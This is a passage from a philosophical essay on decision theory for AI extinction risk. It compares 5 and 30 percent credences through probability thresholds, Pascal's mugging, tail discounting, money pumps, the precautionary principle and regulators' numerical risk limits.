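If misery is unlikely, caution makes reducing the risk of extinction more valuable to both Ruth and Karl. Under expected utility theory, the reduction stops being worthwhile for both when the chance of misery reaches 50 percent. With the risk function x², it stops being worthwhile at about 48 percent for Ruth and 37 percent for Karl. Karl's threshold is lower because his good future is less probable to begin with, and a convex risk function gives less weight to making it slightly more likely.

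Between those two figures, Ruth should want to lower the risk of extinction and Karl should not, even though they share the same values and attitude to risk. Here a 30 percent risk calls for a different response from a 5 percent one, but only if survival has a more than one in three chance of leading to a future as bad as the good one is good.

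## Probability thresholds: ignoring small risks, and whether a line could fall between 5 and 30 percent

Extra weight on bad outcomes usually makes Karl's 30 percent risk less than six times as bad as Ruth's 5 percent one. A probability threshold, below which risks have no weight, can have the opposite effect. If the threshold is between 5 and 30 percent, only Karl's risk counts. People have defended thresholds for three centuries, but they had much smaller probabilities in mind.

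### Why anyone would ignore a small probability

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace the idea of treating very small probabilities as zero to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. He was trying to solve a puzzle about the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible game length adds $1 to the average winnings, so the average is infinite. Yet *In Defense of Timidity* points out that few people would pay even $25 to play. Someone who ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 10,000 would count only games that end within 13 tosses, and would value the game at $13.

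The threshold of 1 in 10,000 comes from the naturalist Buffon. It is the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day, which most people ignore. Condorcet argued similarly for 1 in 144,768. An online *Summary* of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's work reports both figures. It adds that Monton, who revived Bernoulli's view in 2019, considers the threshold "subjective within reason".

The modern reason for wanting a threshold is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, so someone who maximises expected utility should probably pay. If she hesitates, the stranger can promise more.

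Philosophers call the willingness to make such choices fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also defines it for harms, as the view that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that fanatics would in practice have to spend their time pursuing minute differences in the probability of infinite value, because nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible.

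None of this separates Ruth's 5 percent from Karl's 30 percent, since they are 500 and 3,000 times Buffon's threshold. Even that threshold is high compared with the risks people act on. Lewis (2023), in *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, observes that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay that defends thresholds, puts the risk of dying in 500 miles of driving at about one in a million. At that rate, Buffon's threshold would let a driver ignore the risk of death on any journey shorter than about 50,000 miles.

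### Two ways to ignore an outcome

The obvious method, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, is to drop every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent and a lottery has a hundred tickets:

| Number of tickets | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | win $1 million |
| 40 | win $100 |
| 54 | nothing |
| 3 | lose $500 |

The average result is about $30,000, nearly all of it from the jackpot. Naive discounting removes the jackpot and the $500 loss, which leaves a 40 percent chance of $100, worth $40. But suppose the organisers replace the forty $100 prizes with forty slightly different ones, from $81 to $120. Each has a 1 percent chance, so naive discounting removes them too, and the lottery's calculated value falls to zero although the lottery has hardly changed.

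Beckstead and Thomas formulate a better method, tail discounting, which drops outcomes according to their rank. With a 5 percent threshold, it ignores the best five tickets and the worst five, except to break ties, and averages the other ninety. The lottery is then worth about $42 with either set of prizes.

In the AI case, Ruth and Karl each have a hundred tickets that read either "good future" or "catastrophe", and the threshold is 10 percent. Ruth's five catastrophe tickets are all among her worst ten, so they drop out and her risk gets no weight. Karl loses ten of his thirty catastrophe tickets and ten good ones, which leaves twenty catastrophes among eighty tickets and gives his risk a weight of 25 percent.

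That result depends on extinction being the worst possibility. If Ruth also saw a 10 percent chance of something worse, it would fill the bottom tenth, and her 5 percent risk of extinction would count. Kosonen therefore argues that tail discounting doesn't remove extinction risk, because she thinks the chance of a future worse than extinction is large enough to matter.

Tail discounting is an extreme form of Buchak's theory in which the risk function is almost flat for probabilities near zero and near one. A curve like this can raise the ratio between Karl's risk and Ruth's above six. The remaining question is whether anyone has a good reason to adopt it.

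### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a woman on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems clearly worth making, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

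They prove that any theory for ranking uncertain prospects must accept one of three things:

- Recklessness, their term for fanaticism, means giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
- Timidity means that in some cases a tiny drop in the probability of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size, however large.
- Non-transitivity means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

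A threshold is a form of timidity. If the woman ignored chances below 10 percent, she would make 2,301 trades and refuse the next. By then her chance of dying that night would be almost 90 percent, so the threshold does little to protect her. Refusing at exactly that point would also be odd, since the next ticket offers ten times as many years and is almost as likely to work.

Another of their examples happens to use a probability of 10 percent. One plan saves 1,000 lives if a raffle ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning comes up. If the same ticket comes up, a second plan saves 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100 and 999 lives the other time. The second plan seems much better, since at worst it saves one life fewer. After a thousand changes of this kind, the final plan has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. Someone who applies naive discounting with a 10 percent threshold has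 to reject even the second plan, because each of its good outcomes has a probability below 10 percent.

The results are even harder to accept for bad outcomes. Under a 10 percent threshold, a 9.9 percent risk of extinction would have no weight, while a 10.1 percent risk of one person catching a cold would have some. The rule would therefore tell a society that had to choose between them to choose the risk of extinction. Beckstead and Thomas call the general principle behind such choices untenable, and they think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about bad outcomes.

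Timidity can also make choices depend on things nobody can affect. Suppose there is a 9.9 percent chance that a distant galaxy contains a million happy people, whatever anyone here does. One project would create a million happy people here in a separate event with a probability of 0.1 percent. Another would create a trillion times as many, but only if the distant people exist. Counting everyone in the universe, the smaller project gives a 10 percent chance of a million happy people, which reaches the threshold. The larger project gives a 9.9 percent chance of far more, which doesn't. The threshold favours the smaller project, although the larger one is 99 times as likely to create anyone.

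A threshold also doesn't rule out long shots just above it. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent. If value has no upper limit, an 11 percent chance of a good enough future is better than any safe future, even if the other 89 percent is extinction. Someone who wanted the threshold out of caution about AI would have to accept that gamble.

These problems don't show that fanaticism is right, because it has serious problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories must violate a very plausible principle, by allowing a gamble to be either better than all its possible results, as the St Petersburg game is, or worse than another gamble that never turns out better. They also show that reckless people should prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good that is certain.

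A ceiling on utility also avoids fanaticism. It is timid too, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of additional good lives has a ceiling. But under expected utility theory, a ceiling leaves the six-to-one ratio between the 30 and 5 percent risks unchanged.

### Circles and money pumps

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that improving the method can't save the view that small probabilities should be ignored. Some lotteries that nobody should ignore consist entirely of improbable outcomes, so a defender needs a procedure for deciding which outcomes to drop. Cibinel argues that any such procedure, including tail discounting, either brings fanaticism back or makes a person's preferences circular.

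*Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives an example of how fanaticism can return even with a threshold. Suppose a gambler ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. A gamble offers ten million units of utility with a probability of 1 in 1.5 million, and a single unit with the same probability, so he would ignore both outcomes. But if he combines them first, he has a chance of about 1.3 in a million of winning five million units on average, which is above the threshold. The gamble now looks excellent because of the larger prize, whose own probability is still below the threshold. The essay proposes combining only outcomes of similar size, but notes that this fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times the last, because every prize would then be ignored.

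A circle can arise if people ignore small differences in probability. Suppose a society disregards any difference in risk of less than ten percentage points, and has three plans:

| Plan | Value if nothing goes wrong | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 0 percent |
| B | 99 | 8 percent |
| C | 100 | 16 percent |

This society prefers B to A, because B is worth one more and the extra 8 points of risk don't count. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But the 16-point difference in risk between A and C does count, so it prefers A to C. A trader could move the society from A to B and from B to C, then charge it a fee to go back to A.

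One reply in *Some thoughts on fanaticism* is to keep a running total. A society that has already moved from A to B would count the full 16 points when considering C, and refuse it. This prevents the loss, but a society that had started with B would accept C. Two societies with the same plan, beliefs and values would make opposite choices because their histories differ.

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that ignoring small probabilities also violates independence, which leads to a different money pump. In an example with invented numbers, Clara decides for a society and ignores any risk of catastrophe below 10 percent. The good future is worth 100 and catastrophe 0. A new technology is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 16 percent risk of catastrophe. She will learn which is true, and can then buy a safeguard that costs 10 and removes the risk.

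1. Before she learns the answer, the risk of going ahead without the safeguard is half of 16 percent, or 8 percent. She gives that no weight. Planning to buy the safeguard if the news is bad would cost her 5 on average and seem to gain nothing, so she would rather not buy it.
2. She can foresee that bad news would raise the risk to 16 percent. She would then count it in full and pay 10 to avoid a loss of 16.
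3. Someone offers to make it impossible for her to buy the safeguard, in exchange for making every outcome worth 1 less. Since she expects to lose 5 otherwise, she accepts.
4. She now has the same 8 percent risk as if she had simply never bought the safeguard, and 1 less in every outcome.

As in Anna's case, an expected utility maximiser would avoid the loss. Clara could avoid it only by resolutely sticking to her original plan. Kosonen considers several ways to escape this money pump and concludes that it undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

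The harm this does depends on the size of the threshold. With Buffon's 1 in 10,000, the risks and costs in an example like Clara's would be a thousand times smaller, so she could lose only a little. Some people may accept that loss in order to refuse Pascal's mugger. With a threshold of 10 percent, the losses can be a substantial part of the value of the whole future.

A fixed threshold also violates continuity. For Clara, a future with a 9.9 percent risk is worth 100, and one with a 10.1 percent risk is worth 89.9. A safe future worth 95 lies between the two, but no level of risk would make the risky future worth exactly 95 to her.

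### Softer thresholds

Some defenders try to remove this jump. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* follows Monton in suggesting that a probability's weight should fall smoothly to zero as the probability approaches the threshold. This rules out fanaticism about probabilities below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas had argued that reweighting probabilities can't prevent fanaticism unless utility has a ceiling, but their argument concerns functions that give every positive probability some weight. But the proposal still implies that nothing with a probability below the threshold can be better than something above it.

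*In Defense of Timidity* proposes a threshold that moves with the context. In its example, the usual threshold is one in a trillion, but it can move anywhere from one in a quadrillion to one in a billion. If two similar prospects lie just on either side of the usual threshold, it moves so that both count. The paper justifies this by arguing that the word "tiny" is vague. No minute change turns a tiny probability into a large one, just as one new resident never turns a small city into a big one.

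Cibinel argues that thresholds that vary with context lead to the same dilemma. Even if they don't, this one doesn't justify ignoring Ruth's risk. No context justifies ignoring a risk above the upper end of the threshold's range, and 5 percent is 50 million times as high as the upper end in the example.

### The chance of making a difference

A threshold is more likely to matter for the chance that a particular action prevents the catastrophe than for the risk of catastrophe itself. Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that people confuse the two. He disagrees both with people who call work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging and with those who reply that it can't be one because the risk of catastrophe is high.

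He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. Whether to pay depends on the chance that paying makes the difference. That chance is very small, because the stranger almost certainly can't do what he promises, so the 50 percent risk of hell is no reason to pay.

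Kosonen's figures show how small that chance can be. According to the *Summary*, she assumes, conservatively in her view, that AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction within a century and that spending $1 billion on safety would remove a hundredth of that risk. The figures for Ruth and Karl below keep her assumption about spending but replace the 0.1 percent with their credences.

| Probability of catastrophe | Chance that $10,000 prevents it | Chance that $1 billion prevents it |
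|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 percent (Ruth) | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 30 percent (Karl) | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 330 |

A donor who applied Buffon's threshold to her own $10,000 would give nothing at either credence. A government with $1 billion to spend would be above the threshold at both. Ruth and Karl would differ only about programmes costing between roughly $33 million and $200 million. A threshold can therefore separate 5 percent from 30 percent, but only for programmes within a certain range of sizes, and only if the money removes a share of the risk rather than a fixed amount.

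People can also have an effect without giving money. Thornley thinks the chance that one person prevents an AI catastrophe is high enough to take seriously, though he doesn't give a number. This is partly because most of his readers are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. A reader of his post adds, in the online discussion *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, that work on AI safety also has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and that people in the field disagree about which projects make things worse. Someone deciding whether to help should subtract that chance from the chance of preventing a catastrophe.

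Kosonen's main reply to the small numbers in the table concerns people acting together. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each of which will probably fail. Suppose 100,000 interceptors each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of deflecting the asteroid. Under Buffon's threshold, nobody has a reason to launch any of them. But if their chances are independent, launching them all has a more than 99 percent chance of success. Kosonen concludes that people should consider the chance that the whole group makes a difference. By her figures, $1 billion reduces the risk by at least 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's.

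A reader commenting on the *Summary* questions why a person should care about the group's chance at all. She can't choose what everyone else does, so her options differ only by her own small effect. If she wants the best results, it isn't clear how the probability of something she can't bring about could be a reason for her to act. Kosonen discusses possible answers, including the rule-utilitarian idea that people should follow the rules that would work best if everyone followed them. The commenter isn't convinced that the consequences of everyone following a rule matter when not everyone will follow it.

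The threshold causes the problem. An expected utility maximiser launches her interceptor if it costs less than 1/20,000 of the damage it might prevent, whatever other people do, as long as the asteroid is still likely to hit. She doesn't need to add up a group's chances because she never ignores her own small chance.

Defenders can also judge a person's choices together. A single mile without a seatbelt carries a risk of about two in a billion, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at around 1 in 100, so it recommends choosing one seatbelt policy for every trip. That is sensible advice for one driver, because her reasoning today affects what she does tomorrow, but a reader of the essay points out that she has much less influence over humanity's policy on extinction.

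These problems mostly disappear for governments. Readers of Thornley's post noted that people who mention the high risk are often discussing what society should do, and that society clearly can reduce the risk. *In Defense of Timidity* accepts that rich societies can have effects above any reasonable threshold, even if individual donors can't.

### Testing a line at 10 percent

None of these writers proposes a threshold as high as 10 percent, but someone who thinks Karl's risk demands attention and Ruth's doesn't would need a line somewhere in that region. To show what such a line would imply, the table gives the value of various reductions in risk when the good future is worth 100. The last column uses the version of tail discounting that removes exactly the best and worst tenths.

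| Change in the risk | Expected utility | Naive line at 10 percent | Tail discounting at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent to zero | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.9 percent to zero | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 to 9.9 percent | 0.2 | 10.1 | 0.125 |
| 30 to 29 percent | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

With a naive line, lowering the risk from 10.1 to 9.9 percent counts as removing all of it. This implies that society should be willing to give up a tenth of the value of the future for that change, about 50 times what it is worth under expected utility theory, and then nothing to remove the remaining 9.9 points. Ruth would refuse to spend even a dollar to eliminate her risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, similarly objects that excluding improbable possibilities makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

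Another problem is that the verdict depends on how people describe the risk. Suppose there is a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, made up of three 4 percent risks: that an AI system seizes power, that someone uses AI to start a pandemic, and that AI causes a nuclear war. The total is above the line, but if people count the three risks separately, each is below it and the whole 12 percent is ignored. Karl's 30 percent would also be ignored if he divided it into four equal parts. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry makes this objection to thresholds in general, and Kosonen observes that there is no guidance on how specific a description should be.

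Time can be divided in the same way. A 30 percent risk over 20 years is about 1.8 percent a year, so if each year's government considered only its own term, none would act. Buffon's threshold has the same weakness, because a daily risk at his level of 1 in 10,000 adds up to 3.6 percent in a year.

The same thing happens with a series of choices. Suppose the good future is worth 100, and a society can take ten separate gambles, each with a 4 percent risk of catastrophe and each adding 1 to that value if it succeeds. Each gamble on its own looks like a gain with no risk. After all ten, the good future is worth 110, but the chance of catastrophe is about 34 percent and the expected value has fallen to about 73.

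### What a fixed unit of assessment can repair

A defender can avoid many of these results by applying the line to the total probability of an AI catastrophe by any route, over the whole relevant period, counting every decision that contributes to it. The three routes then make one risk of 12 percent, Karl's 20 years make one risk of 30 percent, and the ten gambles make one risk of 34 percent. All are above the line, however anyone describes them.

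But she then needs a reason for choosing that unit, and other choices would change Ruth's answer. If Ruth's 5 percent is also her risk for the next 20 years, that is about a quarter of a percent a year. At that rate the risk reaches 10 percent after 41 years, so a long enough period would put her above the line too.

The result also depends on applying the line to AI alone, and people who care about extinction have no obvious reason to apply it to each cause separately. The *Summary* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of going extinct in the next hundred years. If the line applied to that total, the risk would exceed it even if AI contributed only 5 points, and removing those 5 points would count in full. But if progress against pandemics and other dangers lowered the total to 9 percent, removing the same 5 points would count for nothing.

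Including every decision also creates a problem of responsibility. Suppose ten companies each want to take one of the 4 percent gambles. After two of them, the total risk is under 8 percent, which is still ignored. The third raises it to about 11.5 percent, and all of it counts. The third company would seem to bear all the blame, although it did the same thing as the first two. If each company instead considered only its own gamble, all ten could go ahead.

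Fixing the unit doesn't remove the jump between 10.1 and 9.9 percent. Tail discounting can remove it, as the table shows, but it still gives no more than tie-breaking weight to eliminating a 9.9 percent risk. A fixed unit doesn't help Clara either, because she considers the total risk both before and after the news, and that total goes from 8 to 16 percent. Anyone who uses a threshold has this problem if new evidence might move the risk across it, and people's estimates of AI risk are likely to change as evidence comes in.

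### Whether anything singles out 10 percent

The usual reasons for ignoring a probability apply only when it is tiny. Buffon appealed to a risk that people disregard every day, but people don't disregard a 5 percent chance of dying. *In Defense of Timidity* takes another argument from the philosopher Nicholas Smith, that people can't reliably distinguish a very small probability from zero. That is plausible for the mugger's promise, where one in a quadrillion and one in a quintillion feel the same. Ruth may doubt that her figure should be exactly 5 percent, but she can easily distinguish one in 20 from zero.

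*In Defense of Timidity* also argues that averages are a good guide only when a gamble is repeated often enough for the results to even out, and that tiny probabilities would need far too many repetitions. A 5 percent risk does need more repetitions than a 30 percent one, but extinction can happen only once, so Karl's risk has no more chance to average out than Ruth's. If this argument justified ignoring her risk, it would also justify ignoring his.

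The probability scale also has no natural boundary between high and low, as Beckstead and Thomas note. A line at 8 or 14 percent would separate Ruth and Karl as well as one at 10 percent, which stands out mainly because people count in tens. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a post on the website LessWrong, says there has been comparatively little discussion of principled thresholds, and it concerns probabilities small enough for a mugger to exploit.

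A particular measure's costs and benefits can still make 10 percent the right cutoff for it, and a government might choose 10 percent as a limit for practical reasons. Neither requires giving zero weight to smaller risks.

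## Precaution and limits on tolerable risk

A society could also refuse every risk above a certain level, whatever the benefits, instead of ignoring every risk below one. People often understand the precautionary principle this way, and many regulators set limits of this kind. If the limit were between 5 and 30 percent, society could weigh Ruth's risk against the benefits of AI but would have to refuse Karl's.

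### What triggers precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992. Under the declaration, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It requires precautions against threats to health or the environment even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity.

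Both versions specify a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a response, but not a probability. Usually the evidence only has to make the threat scientifically plausible. Anyone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent thinks it plausible, so the principle applies to Ruth's risk as well as Karl's.

Some philosophers turn the principle into a decision rule that uses no probabilities. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest possible regret, where regret is how much better another option would have turned out. Suppose a good future with AI is worth 100, catastrophe 0 and a safe future without AI 80. Maximin favours the safe future, since 80 is better than 0. Minimax regret also favours it, because the largest possible regret is 80 from going ahead and only 20 from refusing. If the safe future were worth 40, those regrets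 would be 40 and 60, and minimax regret would favour going ahead. Ruth and Karl must choose alike under either rule, because neither rule uses their credences.

Maximin can be absurdly cautious, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases that meet four conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them:

- people don't know the probabilities, or know them very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee;
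- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Whether AI meets the second condition is disputed. The condition plausibly holds for someone whose utility is already near its ceiling, but not for someone who hopes AI will cure her illness. If Ruth and Karl had good grounds for their figures, the first condition would fail. Maximin would then no longer apply, and they could use their figures instead.

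### Precautions with risks of their own

The best-known objection is that strong precaution rules out every option. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, points out that banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, and that long tests of new drugs protect some patients while others die waiting. Regulatory spending also carries a risk, because it can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much spending leads to one death ranged from $7 million to $50 million. A proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. At the lowest of those estimates, that cost could have led to almost 30 deaths.

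Sunstein suspects that the precautionary principle seems workable because people look at only some of the risks. They notice losses more than forgone benefits, and new dangers more than familiar ones. The risk of building AI is easy to picture, while the deaths that a delayed medical advance might have prevented are not.

The usual reply is that Sunstein criticizes too broad a version of the principle. Most versions concern only serious harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?* describes a consistency test that the philosopher Daniel Steel adds to the principle. One first decides what harm to avoid, then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence under which the principle doesn't also forbid the precaution.

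As a simplified example, suppose the standard of evidence is a probability and halting AI would itself carry an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, perhaps because society would be less able to stop a pandemic. A trigger at 1 percent would forbid both halting and going ahead, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. The trigger has to be above 8 percent to permit the halt, and if it is just above 8 percent, it forbids going ahead on Karl's credence but not on Ruth's. If halting carried only a 2 percent risk, a trigger just above 2 percent would permit the halt and forbid going ahead on either credence. So a precautionary trigger can fall between 5 and 30 percent, but only if the precaution is itself quite dangerous.

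### Ranking catastrophe first

Bartha and DesRoches proposed a formal version of the principle in 2021. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets it out with two utility functions. The first, u₁, is −1 if catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. Option B is better than option A if either

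- B has the higher expected value of u₁, or
- the two are equal on u₁ and B has the higher expected value of u₂.

The expected value of u₁ is the negative of the probability of catastrophe, so one picks the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and uses everything else only to break ties. The model is called "lexical" because dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

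This avoids paralysis, because some option always has the lowest risk or ties for it. If halting AI carries an 8 percent risk, Ruth should go ahead, since 5 is less than 8, and Karl should halt. If halting carries a 2 percent risk, both should halt. The cutoff is the risk of halting, regardless of how large AI's benefits are.

On u₁ the expected losses are 0.05 for Ruth and 0.30 for Karl, so Karl's is still six times Ruth's. The model drops only the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. It keeps independence, so the value of a risk is still linear in its probability. The model treats catastrophe as different in kind from ordinary goods, but Ruth's risk and Karl's are both risks of catastrophe, so they differ only in degree.

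The drawback is that no ordinary benefit can make up for extra risk, so a society would have to give up half its income to lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion. Steel and Bartha reply in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) that the model can still recommend a balance between preventing disasters and other concerns. It can certainly balance one catastrophe against another. If the first billion dollars spent on AI safety removes two percentage points of risk and the second removes one, while the first billion spent on pandemics removes one and a half, a society with two billion should spend one on each. A society that needs money to prevent later catastrophes also has a reason not to ruin its economy now.

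Bartha and DesRoches defend the model mainly as a faithful account of how people reason about precaution in actual cases. They also argue that when the stakes are high and nobody can state the probabilities precisely, a simple rule may give better results than an expected-utility calculation based on invented numbers. Stefánsson accepts that this may be so, but finds it very hard to believe that the rule is correct as a theory of what is better.

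### Adding a limit to the rule

Stefánsson illustrates the problem using the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some critics feared in 2008 would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, reviewed its safety and concluded that the collisions posed no danger. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justified, but he doubts that anyone could be absolutely certain the critics were wrong. The lexical rule would have forbidden switching the machine on if doing so carried any more risk than leaving it off.

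The obvious fix, ignoring risks below some limit and giving absolute priority to avoiding those above it, means that a tiny change in the evidence can have enormous effects. Suppose the limit is one in a million and the estimated risk is 0.9 in a million, so that a modest scientific benefit is enough to justify the experiment. If one more professor's doubts raise the estimate to 1.1 in a million, the experiment can't be justified however large its benefit.

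A vague limit causes other problems. Suppose God offers a government a series of deals, each with slightly more economic growth and a slightly higher risk of extinction than the one before. If no single step crosses the limit, the government should prefer each deal to the previous one. But the last deal is clearly too risky, so the government should also prefer the first deal to the last, which makes its preferences circular. It could instead say that, somewhere in the middle, neither of two neighbouring deals is permissible, but then it can't choose at all. Stefánsson's trilemma is the choice between extreme sensitivity, circular preferences and paralysis.

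He thinks defenders of the model would probably accept the first branch for extinction. That is reasonable for a limit used as a practical rule. A speed limit of 70 doesn't imply that driving at 71 is much worse than driving at 69. But anyone who thinks a 30 percent risk differs in kind from a 5 percent one must use the limit to judge how bad a risk is, and so must accept that risks just above the limit really are much worse than risks just below it.

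The model also needs a line between catastrophes and lesser harms. Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that extinction may be all or nothing, but an "equally permanent loss" is harder to define. In an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, about 80 percent of the 21 people who answered one question did not count AI taking control of the world as "doom" by itself. In two other questions, the median answer was 15 percent both for an AI catastrophe with mass loss of life and for AI taking control without such a catastrophe. A person who held both credences would put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if she counted only the first outcome and 30 percent if she counted both, so her definition would determine whether the risk was above a limit of 20 percent.

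### Judging parts and wholes

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves two results about people who want to be precautionary but also accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. Stefánsson thinks nearly everyone accepts some such trade-offs. One of his examples is AI research, which most people supported for benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnoses, although it plausibly made a catastrophe more likely.

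If such people ignore small differences in risk, their preferences can be circular, as with the three plans with risks of 0, 8 and 16 percent. If they use a fixed limit instead, they avoid this problem, but they can approve every part of a plan and still reject the whole. For example, they might find each of several farm chemicals safe enough but all of them together too dangerous, even if the chemicals don't interact.

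A limit on the risk of each AI model would have the same weakness as in the case of the ten companies, whose gambles each fell below the line but together exceeded it. Stefánsson argues that to avoid this, a regulator would have to judge all the products it will ever consider together, which is impossible. It could instead cap the total risk, but once the cap was reached, it would have to refuse models no more dangerous than those it had already approved.

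A person who accepts no trade-offs avoids both results but returns to the strict lexical rule, under which no risk is small enough to be acceptable.

### The limits that regulators use

Regulators of dangerous industries have had numerical limits for decades. In the United States, the goals of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, concern people who live near a nuclear power plant:

- An average person's risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents.
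- The population's risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 percent of its cancer risk from all other causes.

If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first goal allows about one death per two million people a year. The goals are not regulations, but the NRC uses them to shape its rules, for example when it decides whether existing plants need safety improvements. Many countries also have a goal for each reactor, commonly no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per year.

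Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below a lower limit, it is broadly acceptable. In between, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. Risktec, a consultancy, gives the usual figures as the yearly chance that a particular person will be killed:

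| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Regulators based these numbers on risks that people already lived with, and on consultation. HSE first used 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that workers in high-risk groups already faced. The three regions come from a document on nuclear power stations that HSE published in 1988 and revised in 1992, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. When HSE later extended the approach to other industries, over 150 people and organisations commented on the draft. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that none of them identified an area where the proposed limits would cause difficulties.

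The American goals have a similar history. NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* describes two public workshops in 1981, four public meetings in 1982 and a two-year evaluation before the final statement in 1986. Many industry commenters wanted 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, so the goals could have been ten times as permissive.

None of these bodies derived its limit from a theory of rational choice or intended a single limit to apply to every hazard. The 1992 British document notes that some hazards are arguably easier to accept than others, so the same limits need not apply to every industry.

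A yearly limit has to be converted to a total before it can be compared with Ruth's 5 percent. Someone who worked for 50 years at the British limit of 1 in 1,000 would have a 4.9 percent chance of being killed by the job, so a regulator has tolerated a risk of death about as high as Ruth's. But the worker is paid, has some choice about taking the job, and would usually not die along with everyone else.

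British guidance is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that killed eight billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. Large asteroids alone pose a greater risk. HSE never proposed this calculation, and the result suggests that industrial limits can't simply be scaled up to extinction.

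### Limits proposed for AI

The most frequently cited precedent comes from the American project to build the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The interview was published in 1959, long after the decision, and Compton did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

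The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the risk of extinction caused by AI to the order of one in 100 million a year. Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, is much more permissive. In 2023 he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said his own might be as high as 2 percent.

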